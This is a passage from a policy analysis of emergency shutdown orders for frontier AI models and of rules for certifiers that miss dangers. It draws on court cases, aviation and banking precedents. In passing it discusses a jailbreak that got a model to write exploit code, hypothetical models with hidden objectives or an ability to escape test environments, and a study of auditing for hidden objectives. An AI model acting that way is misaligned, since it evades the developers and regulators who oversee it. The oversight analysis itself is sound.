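California's report would let a developer challenge a shutdown order in court from the start and seek a temporary injunction, according to UA.News. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services' later investigation and updated safety guidance could improve future decisions, but would come too late to help the company already under an order. A legislator turning the report into a bill should add a deadline for the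 first ruling and a date on which the order lapses.

Computer Weekly reports that British ministers would have to give data centre operators as much notice as possible, so that operators could go to the High Court. With enough notice, an operator could start its case before the shutdown. But a developer that rents space in the data centre might hear of the order only from its landlord, and may have more to lose. The clause should therefore require notice to both.

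### When the government may act before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government from taking anyone's property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a hearing first. The Supreme Court has long allowed exceptions in emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), it let Chicago seize and destroy food that inspectors considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let inspectors immediately stop mining that endangered the public. The law entitled mine operators who asked for temporary relief to a decision within five days.

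*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) is the leading case on how much process the government owes. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits and argued that he should have had a hearing before the payments stopped. The Court weighed three things:

1. How much the private person stands to lose.
2. How likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk.
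3. The government's interest, including what the extra safeguard would cost.

Eldridge lost. The Court thought disability decisions relied on fairly dependable medical reports, and he would get his missed payments if he won a later hearing.

A developer whose model the government has halted has a better argument than Eldridge had on the first two points. It can't recover lost sales by winning later, and a start-up could be bankrupt by then. Evidence gathered in the first hours is also much less dependable than a medical file. In June the evidence was a disputed report from one company, and an hour's call between engineers would have been an easy safeguard to add.

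The government has a far stronger argument on the third point, because people could die if it waited. A court would therefore probably allow an immediate halt if officials gave whatever warning they could and held a proper hearing soon afterwards. The government's case weakens as the halt continues, because the developer's losses grow and officials who have had a week to test the model can no longer claim they had no time to check.

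*Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* (Raul, 2026) lists a due process claim among Anthropic's arguments against the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. An AI developer's customers would find such a claim harder to make. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents had no constitutional right to a hearing before the government stopped funding care at their nursing home, because the decision affected them only indirectly. A business that depends on a halted model is in a similar position, so a statute would have to give it a right to be heard.

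### Aviation's emergency orders

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke the certificates that pilots and airlines need to fly. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, and the appeal normally puts the order on hold. If the FAA declares an emergency, the order takes effect at once. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the Board to review whether there is an emergency, and the Board must rule within five days. If it finds no emergency, the holder can keep flying while the appeal continues. The Board must decide the appeal itself within 60 days of its filing.

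Congress added the five-day review in 2000, after pilots complained for years that the FAA declared emergencies too freely. Their best-known example was Bob Hoover, a famous air-show pilot whom the FAA grounded in 1993 over his medical fitness.

The AI Kill Switch Act uses the same two periods, 48 hours and five days, but lets the Secretary review their own order. Having an independent board do that review instead would improve the bill without slowing the process.

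A board can decide quickly whether the danger is too urgent to wait for a full appeal, because it does not yet have to decide the rest of the case. But for many years, the NTSB's rules required its judges to assume at this stage that the FAA's factual allegations were true. Judges could therefore correct the FAA if it had exaggerated the urgency, but not if it had its facts wrong. The central dispute in June was about a factual question, whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done. A reviewer of an AI halt should test at least that kind of claim within the five days.

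NTSB judges also have far more practice than any AI board would have at first, because they hear aviation cases regularly. A pilot's logbook is also easier to read than the records of a thousand software agents.

### Halts that end before a court rules

The order that Lutnick served in June ended on 30 June. He did not serve it under any of the House bills, and aviation's rules did not apply to it.

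| Procedure | Last day to ask for review | Last day for a decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 14 June | 19 June | The Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | 22 June | 22 July | The Secretary or a hearing officer the Secretary picks |
| Aviation's emergency review | 14 June | 19 June | An independent board |

Neither bill guaranteed a court ruling by the end of June. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Anthropic could have petitioned the appeals court on the first day, but the judges could have taken months to rule. Under the FRONTIER Act, it might have had to wait until 27 July before it could go to court.

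Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June order, had good reason to want a quick ruling. It described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026) and claimed that every day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). But by 7 July it had dropped the suit (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026) because the order had been lifted.

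American courts normally dismiss a challenge to an order that has ended. They make an exception if that kind of dispute is likely to end before a court can rule and the same party can reasonably expect to face it again. Legion could have tried to use this exception, since the Commerce Department had stated that it "reserves the right to reevaluate" the controls, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But Legion would have had to show that it was reasonably likely to lose a model again, which is uncertain because the next order might concern a different developer.

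The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979). New York's racing authorities had suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. State law gave them 30 days after a hearing to reach a decision, so he could easily have served the whole suspension before they ruled. The Court accepted that they could suspend him without a prior hearing, but held that they owed him a prompt one afterwards. A company halted for three weeks could make the same complaint about the FRONTIER Act, under which the decision may come on the fortieth day.

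The government would probably cite *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) in reply. In that case, the Court allowed a suspended bank president to wait up to 90 days for a decision on his suspension. But a grand jury had already indicted him, so an independent body had looked at some evidence. The FRONTIER Act allows a provisional order before anyone independent has looked at the evidence behind it.

Courts can rule quickly. Judge Lin heard Anthropic's challenge to the supply-chain designation on 24 March and ruled two days later. *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, a blog post by thezvi, reports that she delayed the ruling's effect by seven days and notes that the issues needed no technical background. A dispute about a model's hacking ability would need it. A statute should therefore require a ruling within five days on whether an emergency exists and leave the harder technical questions for a fuller hearing. Dodd-Frank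 also sets a deadline, giving a judge 24 hours.

### Secret evidence

A quick review isn't worth much if the reviewer has to take the government's word for the danger. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* criticised the June decision as one made in private by a few people in response to non-public reports. Judges also tend to defer to officials on national security and technical matters, and an AI halt may involve both.

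The appeals court in Washington set a minimum for what the government must disclose in *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014). President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell four wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. The court held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it, but it did not require the government to disclose classified evidence. The FRONTIER Act seems to require more disclosure, since it entitles the developer to "all information on which the Secretary relied", with no exception for classified information. The government would surely resist handing over intelligence reports, so the bill needs a procedure for them.

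Britain uses security-cleared lawyers called special advocates, who see the secret evidence and argue for the person who isn't allowed to see it. After seeing it, they generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission. This is a serious handicap in an AI case, because the developer's engineers are most likely to spot a technical mistake. A statute could allow a few of those engineers to get clearance in advance and see the evidence under a duty of secrecy.

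Independent testers can check some secret evidence without knowing its source. If an informant reports that a model can break into a particular kind of network, a tester can give the model that task and then give other models the same task. A secret report that foreign spies are using the model is harder to check, because no test of the model would show whether it is true.

Judges would need expert help to review an order. The US surveillance court can already appoint outside experts with security clearance, including experts in communications technology. An AI law could create a similar panel, with several technical reviewers on call. The government would have to vet them beforehand, since a clearance can take months. Reviewers should have their own access to the model. They should not have worked recently for the developer or its rivals, or have advised the official who issued the order.

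### Expiry dates and growing majorities

Officials can easily leave an emergency order in force, because ending it takes a decision and people may blame them if things then go wrong. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can renew a national emergency every year, and presidents have kept renewing the one declared over Iran in 1979. Congress can end an emergency only by passing a resolution, which the president can veto.

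Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor, proposed the opposite default in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written with terrorist attacks in mind. The executive could use emergency powers alone for a week or two. The powers would then lapse unless the legislature renewed them, by a simple majority for the first two months, 60% for the next two, 70% for the two after that, and 80% for every later renewal. These rising thresholds would let a smaller and smaller minority end the emergency as the panic faded. Ackerman drew on South Africa's constitution, which requires a majority of the National Assembly for the first extension of a state of emergency and 60% for later ones.

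If this scheme had applied to the June order and had let the executive act alone for one week, Congress would have needed these votes, assuming every member voted.

| To keep the order in force | Share needed | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 19 June | No vote | None | None |
| Until 19 August | Simple majority | 51 | 218 |
| Until 19 October | 60% | 60 | 261 |
| Until 19 December | 70% | 70 | 305 |
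| For each two months after that | 80% | 80 | 348 |

The first vote might have been valuable. If the order had been due to lapse on 19 June unless Congress supported it, Lutnick would have had a strong reason to answer the four House members who had written to him the day before.

Adrian Vermeule argued in 2006 that Ackerman's proposal defeats itself, because a legislature panicked enough to need such restraints could also vote to remove them. A simple majority could repeal an ordinary statute that required an 80% vote. The objection is fair in a national panic, but most AI halts would alarm far fewer people than a terrorist attack. David Cole, another law professor, thought Ackerman underestimated the courts. His criticism applies well to AI, because a halt usually concerns one company's conduct, which courts are better suited to judge than politicians.

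A vote on one named company could be unlawful as well as unwise. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular person without a trial. A court might accept that a safety measure isn't a punishment, but the company would argue that it was. The company and its rivals could also lobby the few legislators needed to block an extension.

A more basic problem is that an AI model doesn't become safer as public alarm fades. A model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus in June could still do so in December, and 31 senators could put it back on sale. Ackerman's plan works best if an ordinary procedure can take over from the emergency one, but the FRONTIER Act appears to have no ordinary power to withdraw a model. It also bars officials from using other laws against an imminent catastrophic risk.

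Requiring growing majorities would work better as a limit on long halts. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order served on 12 June could last until 27 July, and a final order issued that day until 25 October. The Secretary could then renew it indefinitely. Congress could instead require a simple majority for the renewal to 23 January 2027, 60% for the next one, to 23 April, and 70% after that. Senate Democrats would need four Republican votes for the 60% renewal. By the first vote, the Secretary would have had more than four months to make the case, and a court would have had time to examine it.

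### Conditions for lifting the order

An expiry date protects a developer from an order that officials forget about, but a developer that has fixed the problem shouldn't have to wait for the order to expire. The June order set no conditions for lifting it, and Just Security urged the Commerce Department to publish the steps that would resolve the department's concern. The FRONTIER Act requires both kinds of order to include criteria for rescission and to describe the repair if one is possible. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the criteria or the imminent risk is gone.

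A developer can apply for this at any time, and the Secretary has 14 days to decide. The bill sets no consequence for missing that deadline. It would be stronger if the developer could go straight to a judge when the Secretary misses it. This is particularly important because the order normally covers modified versions of the model, so a developer that had retrained its model to remove the danger would still need the Secretary's permission to run it.

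A tester should be able to check the criteria for ending an order, and a developer should be able to meet them. For the Fable 5 jailbreak, Lutnick could have required an outside tester to confirm that Anthropic blocked the reported technique in at least 99% of attempts. Anthropic's new classifier would have met that condition, according to the company's own tests.

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people, and set no end date. When it lifted the order in November 2020, it published the software changes, wiring work and pilot training required before each aircraft could return to service. An AI regulator probably couldn't write such a detailed list on the first day, but it could immediately state a provisional test for lifting its order and revise that test within a week.

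### Who pays for a wrongful halt

Neither House bill provides any compensation, and the Constitution is unlikely to require it. The Fifth Amendment requires payment when the government takes private property for public use, but courts rarely treat a temporary restriction as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation, so a developer would be very unlikely to be paid for an 18-day halt.

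Full compensation would be expensive, and an official might leave a dangerous system running to avoid paying it. A company earning $20 billion a year from a model would lose nearly $1 billion of sales in 18 days, although it would save some of the cost of running the model.

The Environmental Protection Agency once had to compensate the owners of pesticides that it suspended and then banned, and critics thought the cost discouraged it from acting. In 1988, Congress required a special appropriation for payments to manufacturers, but kept compensation for farmers left with stocks they couldn't use. An AI law could distinguish between developers and customers in the same way. Customers did nothing to cause the emergency and usually know less about the model than its developer, so they have the stronger claim, at least for the cost of moving to another system.

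A developer should receive some compensation if the evidence available at the time did not justify the order. It should not be compensated just because a reasonable suspicion turned out to be wrong, since officials would then have to be certain before acting. The payments could come from a fund financed by fees on all large developers, which would keep the cost out of the regulator's budget. A cap on the compensation for each halt would prevent one halt from emptying the fund.

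Allowing companies to claim nominal damages, which may be a single dollar, would help courts review halts that end before a ruling. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), the Supreme Court held that such a claim can let a case continue after the disputed conduct has stopped. The federal government is normally immune from these claims, so Congress would have to permit them. A company could then get a ruling on an 18-day halt months after it ended, and officials considering a similar order would know whether the last one had been lawful.

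## Acting automatically when a certifier has missed a risk

If a certifier approves a dangerous model, every other model that passed the same tests may be dangerous too. Officials must then decide quickly which approvals remain valid, while the certifier and several developers have strong reasons to want all of them upheld. An automatic trigger would decide much of this in advance.

Suppose 5% of new models have a certain danger, such as a hidden ability to break out of a test environment, and a certifier's test catches 98% of those. A model that passes has about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. Then somebody finds the danger in a model that passed, and learns that the test can't detect it at all. Passing was no evidence of safety, so the chance for every other model that passed returns to 5%. With ten such models, the chance that at least one is dangerous rises from about 1% to 40%.

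How far the doubt spreads depends on why the certifier missed the danger.

| Cause of the miss | Approvals that become doubtful |
|---|---|
| The test could not detect the danger | Every approval based on that test, including other certifiers' |
| The certifier was careless, or gave in to pressure | All of that certifier's approvals |
| The developer withheld information | All of that developer's approvals, whoever gave them |
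| The behaviour is rare and did not occur during the test | Mostly this one |

Nobody is likely to know the cause on the first day, so the law needs a default.

### The new certifiers

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency will designate some AI auditors as independent verification organizations. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider the auditors' expertise and independence, and bars these organizations from accepting a fee that depends on the result. No developer has to hire one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

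AB 1405 covers anyone who audits an AI system's internal controls for compliance with state law. From 2029, these auditors must register with the same agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They can't audit their own work, and their reports must list anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess.

Governor Newsom's September executive order made some deadlines earlier. Asianet Newsable reports that the agency must publish its criteria for independent verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027. The order, as reported, does not change the 1 January 2028 deadline that SB 813 sets for procedures to suspend an organization. California could therefore designate certifiers months before it has rules for suspending them.

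The state's November report would go further. According to CalMatters, it proposes that California license certifiers, with the power to revoke their licences, and consider assigning evaluations itself instead of letting developers hire whom they like. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would also license certifiers at federal level, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill relies on a registry at the Commerce Department.

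| Scheme | Who chooses the certifier | Who receives the findings | When the certifier can lose its status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | The developer, if it wants one | Not specified | Misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak security, or doubts about its integrity or competence |
| AB 1405 | The developer | The developer | A violation of the law, after notice and a chance to fix or contest it |
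| California's November report | Possibly the state | State regulators, unredacted | Too little independence or technical expertise |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Apparently the developer, from the registry | The Commerce Department, within 72 hours, if a threat is imminent | Press accounts mention no rule |
| June draft of the FRONTIER Act | The developer, twice a year | The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Failure to follow the law's requirements |

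None of these schemes clearly makes a missed danger a reason to act against the certifier. SB 813 comes closest, because a serious enough miss could cast doubt on a certifier's competence. But the yearly report it requires from each certifier covers methods and funding, not mistakes. Under AB 1405, the audit report goes to the developer, so the state might learn of a miss only if somebody complained.

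An automatic trigger would also have little effect in California today, because a developer can run a model without a certificate. Suspending a certificate might embarrass the company but would not stop it from running the model. The November report would change this by making independent testing compulsory throughout training, development and deployment, according to the governor's announcement in Random Lengths News.

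Under an abandoned version of SB 813, a court would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if a certifier had approved the model at the time it injured someone, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the certifier could have withdrawn approval from a model that no longer met its requirements, and the attorney general could have revoked the certifier's status. But if the certifier had missed the danger, its certificate would have made it harder for victims to sue. The enacted law is safer in this respect because it makes an audit relevant in court but not conclusive.

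### Pressure to keep the laboratories content

Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". According to CalMatters, he said auditors want the labs to keep working with them. The testimony is fairly credible because it goes against METR's own interests. It identifies a weakness in the rules on payment, though it does not show that METR or anyone else has softened a finding.

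SB 813 and Anthropic's draft both forbid certification fees that depend on the result. A laboratory can obey that rule and still hire a more agreeable certifier next year. It can also pressure a certifier that charges nothing by giving it less access to the next model.

If the state assigned certifiers, a laboratory could not replace one for being too strict. There is good evidence from pollution control that this kind of independence makes auditors more honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Some factories chose and paid their own auditors as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely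 that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited also polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so random assignment explains only part of the result. An AI certifier also needs far more help from the developer than someone measuring chimney smoke needs from a factory, so a state that assigned certifiers would also have to guarantee them access.

### Defining a miss

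A statute could count something as a certifier miss if it meets four conditions:

1. The danger was present in the version that the certifier tested.
2. It was of a kind that the certifier had agreed to look for, or that the law required it to look for.
3. The certifier did not report it.
4. Somebody else later demonstrated it, and an independent tester repeated the demonstration.

The first condition protects a certifier if the developer introduced the danger after certification, for instance by giving the model new tools. The second needs a legal minimum for what certifiers must look for, since they could otherwise protect themselves by agreeing to look for very little. A general warning that undiscovered flaws may exist should not count as a report, because every certifier would add one.

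The law should grade a miss by the harm it could have caused, even if no harm has occurred yet. A *near miss* is a flaw that would not have changed the decision to approve the model, or that a second tester caught before release. A *serious miss* is a flaw that should have led the certifier to refuse approval or demand a repair. A *grave miss* is a flaw that could have killed people or let the system escape its developer's control.

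A small public panel of technical experts, similar to the boards that investigate air accidents, should decide whether a certifier has missed a risk. The certifier should not decide, because it would be judging its own work. Nor should the developer, which would usually want to keep its approval but might also welcome a chance to get rid of a strict certifier. Rival certifiers should not decide either, because they could gain customers from a finding that the certifier missed something.

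The panel would only find facts and assign a grade, and the statute would set the consequences. The panel would still have some discretion, because if it disliked the consequences it could refuse to find a miss or grade it too leniently. It would help to set a deadline after which the law would treat the case as a serious miss until the panel ruled.

### What follows without another decision

The deadlines below are only suggestions, but they show how such a sequence could work.

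| Day | What has happened | What follows automatically |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Somebody reports a danger and explains how to demonstrate it | The panel tries to repeat the demonstration |
| 2 | The panel succeeds | A second certifier retests the model with its own methods; the first stops using the doubtful test for new approvals |
| 9 | The panel finds a near miss | It publishes the finding and the certifier corrects the test; existing approvals stand |
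| 9 | The panel finds a serious miss | Every approval based on the test becomes provisional, and other certifiers have 30 days to retest those models |
| 9 | The panel finds a grave miss | All the certifier's approvals lapse until other certifiers have retested the models; meanwhile, their developers can't release a successor or start a larger training run |

Even after a grave miss, models already in use would keep running during the retests. In the earlier example, each of the other models had a 5% chance of being dangerous. At that probability, switching a model off before the retest makes sense only if leaving a dangerous model on would do more than 19 times as much harm as halting a safe one. Some dangers are that bad, but an official should decide case by case whether to halt a model, using the ordinary emergency power. The automatic retests would give the official better evidence within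 days.

A hold on the next training run is easier to justify because nobody depends on a model that does not exist yet. The successor may inherit the danger, particularly if the developer uses the suspect model to write its code or produce its training data. The hold costs money because expensive chips may stand idle, but in November Anthropic accepted a delay of at least six weeks without being ordered to. The hold should end as soon as the developer's current model passes the retest, or after 30 days if the retest has found no danger by then.

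AB 1405 bars the agency from removing an auditor from the registry without notice and a chance to respond. This design also avoids a conflict with that rule, because the trigger would affect the approvals and leave the certifier on the registry. The certifier would still lose business, so it should get a hearing within days of the finding.

### The Fable 5 bypass as a test case

The public facts about Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 fit some parts of this definition better than others. The flaw was very probably present when outside testers examined the safeguards, because Amazon's researchers found it within about two days of launch. Nothing public suggests that any tester had reported it, and Anthropic's general warning about narrow jailbreaks would not count as a report.

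The second condition is doubtful because Amazon's jailbreak was apparently narrow. Failing to find it would count as a miss if the law had required the testers to look for any technique that produced exploit code, but not if it had required them to look only for universal jailbreaks.

The outcome would then depend on how grave the miss was. If much weaker models could reproduce the exploit, as Anthropic claimed, this was at most a near miss. The panel could have checked that claim. Jassy told the Treasury about the jailbreak on 11 June. Under the timetable above, counting from that day, a second certifier would have started work by 13 June and the panel would have ruled by 20 June, with Fable 5 still on sale. If testers had turned the narrow jailbreak into a universal one during the retest, the panel could have found a grave miss, and officials would have had a much better reason for a shutdown.

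In this case, panel members drawn from the American and British government bodies that had tested the safeguards before the launch would have been judging their colleagues. Suspending every tester involved would have left few people able to test the safeguards again.

### How many misses prove that a certifier is bad

Even a good certifier will eventually miss a danger. Suppose that a good certifier misses 2% of dangers, a bad one misses 10%, and the law suspends any certifier with two or more misses in its last 40 certifications. The table assumes that each certified system contained one danger and that somebody later discovered every miss.

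| Certifications | Misses needed for suspension | Chance of suspending the good certifier | Chance of suspending the bad certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 19% | 92% |
| 40 | 3 | 5% | 78% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.4% | 8% |
| 5 | 1 | 10% | 41% |

These figures come from the binomial distribution. If a certifier misses each danger with probability *p*, the chance of two or more misses in *n* certifications is

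1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

With 40 certifications, suspending a certifier after either two or three misses is a usable rule. Suspending after two catches nearly all bad certifiers but also suspends almost one in five good ones. Waiting for a third spares more good certifiers but lets more bad ones through.

With five certifications, the rule of two misses is almost useless because it leaves the bad certifier in business 92% of the time. Five is more realistic than 40, since only a few companies build frontier models. A certifier that issued five certifications a year would need eight years to reach 40, and by then its staff, its tests and the models would all have changed.

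A bad certifier would be harder to catch in practice than the table suggests, because many certified models will contain no danger to miss and some misses may go unnoticed. If people discovered only half the misses, the rule of two misses in 40 would catch the bad certifier 60% of the time instead of 92%.

Acting on a single miss would mean relying on weak evidence about the certifier. Suppose one certifier in five is bad. If a certifier misses a risk in one of five certifications, the chance that it is bad is still only about 52%. That justifies retesting the models it approved, but hardly justifies closing it down.

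With so few frontier models, the trigger has to depend on the severity of a single miss and on near misses. A severe miss justifies immediate retests even if the certifier was just unlucky, because the other models may be dangerous either way. Near misses help because there are more of them. Suppose they are five times as common as full misses for both certifiers, so that the good certifier has a near miss in 10% of its certifications and the bad one in 50%. A rule that requires at least two near misses in five certifications would then flag the bad certifier 81% of the time and the good one 8% of the time. These rates are invented, and near misses may not predict serious misses well, but regulators could find out by recording both.

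A regulator can also create its own evidence by giving certifiers models in which it has planted dangers. American rules already require medical laboratories to analyse samples whose contents they don't know, and a laboratory that does badly in two rounds out of three can lose permission to run that test. Testing certifiers on forty planted dangers would produce in months a record that might take eight years to build from real certifications.

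In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. One exercise can't establish how often certifiers normally miss risks, but it suggests that a certifier with poor access may miss what others would find, and the law should not then put all the blame on the certifier. Models planted to test certifiers must look like ordinary work, because certifiers will take special care if they recognise a test.

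### Two precedents

#### Failing banks

During the 1980s, American regulators let many insolvent savings banks stay open in the hope they would recover, and the eventual losses were enormous. In 1991 Congress responded with *prompt corrective action*, which forces regulators to act when a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs its losses, falls below fixed thresholds. A bank below the first of these thresholds must submit a plan to rebuild its capital and faces limits on its growth. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets or less, the regulator generally has 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship, unless the regulator can justify another course.

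In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that every bank that had failed since 2008 after going through the procedure because of falling capital had cost the deposit insurance fund money. Relative to assets, the losses were about as large as at failed banks that had not gone through it. The auditors explained that bad loans, weak earnings and poor management usually appear before capital falls, and by the time they have reduced a bank's capital, it may be beyond rescue. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised shortly before it failed.

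Regulators told the auditors that the procedure encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. The banks in the comparison also differed in other ways, so losses might have been even higher without the procedure.

Like a low capital ratio at a bank, a confirmed miss appears only after the certifier's work has been poor for some time. The auditors wanted bank regulators to consider adding triggers based on earlier signs of trouble. For a certifier, those signs would be near misses, failures to catch dangers planted as tests, and a sudden loss of experienced staff.

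#### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA lets aircraft makers' own employees do much of its checking. At Boeing, such employees helped certify the 737 MAX, whose new flight-control software could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. A House committee reported in 2020 that some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test result and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. These employees faced a stronger version of the problem Saurous described, because they were checking the company that employed them.

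The first crash came in October 2018. The FAA told pilots how to respond if the fault recurred, and let the aircraft keep flying. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a repair there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The second crash came on 10 March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the European Union the day after. On 12 March the FAA still said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. It grounded it on 13 March, when new evidence linked the two crashes.

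The FAA's delay after the second crash was embarrassing, but its failure to act in the four months after the first led to more deaths. If a rule had sent the software to independent engineers as soon as investigators suspected it, the engineers would have had over three months to test it before the second crash. They might still have missed the danger or failed to persuade anyone of it. But a retest would have been far easier to justify than automatically grounding the aircraft after one crash, since most crashes have causes other than the design.

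Missing the risk also damaged trust in the FAA's other work. European regulators used to rely heavily on its approvals, but they reviewed the 737 MAX themselves before letting it fly again in January 2021.

### How certifiers and rivals would respond

A certifier that could lose all its approvals over one mistake has a strong motive to hide it. American aviation has a partial remedy. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety incidents, and the FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and there was no accident or crime. An AI law could similarly protect a certifier's own licence if it promptly reported a miss, while still requiring the retests. This would keep some careless certifiers in business, so the protection should not cover repeated misses of the same kind. AB 1405 would also help, because it protects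 employees who report an auditor's violations and requires auditors to keep their records for ten years.

Certifiers might also refuse the hardest cases. The best certifier could then have the worst record if it alone accepted the most capable models. The regulator could therefore count the dangers a certifier found as well as those it missed. The state could also prevent refusals by assigning models to certifiers and requiring them to accept the work. But a certifier might then have to test for dangers it knew little about, and would probably charge more to cover the risk. If fees rose too far, small developers would suffer most.

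Rivals would have reasons to allege that a certifier missed a risk. A competing certifier could win customers, and a competing developer could delay someone else's training run. Under the sequence above, no approval changes until the panel has repeated the demonstration, and this requirement would eliminate most false claims. The law could also require companies that report a missed risk to pay a deposit, refundable if the panel can repeat what they reported. This would burden honest companies whose evidence is incomplete, and the panel would still spend time on bad reports. Employees, academics and independent researchers should not have to pay the deposit.

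The most serious objection is that one error could stop the whole industry. There may be only a handful of certifiers. California business groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. If three certifiers shared the work equally and one lost its approvals, the other two would each have 50% more work, plus the retests. The risk would be greater if every certifier used the same method, because they would tend to make the same mistakes and one flaw in the method would put every approval in doubt. BSA, a software industry group, objected that SB 813 could favour particular methods too early.

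The case of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen illustrates the risk of suspending a certifier too completely. After a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron, the firm gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed and its clients had moved to a few large competitors.

Leaving current models in use, limiting the hold to 30 days and retesting the most capable models first would all keep a missed risk from halting the industry. However, a model with the same undiscovered danger could still be running during those 30 days. The law should also require at least two certifiers with different methods for each frontier model, so that an approval does not depend on a single test. This could nearly double the cost of certification. A surcharge on certification fees, which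 California's report suggests as a way to fund public computing, could pay for spare testers, but developers would have to pay the surcharge too.
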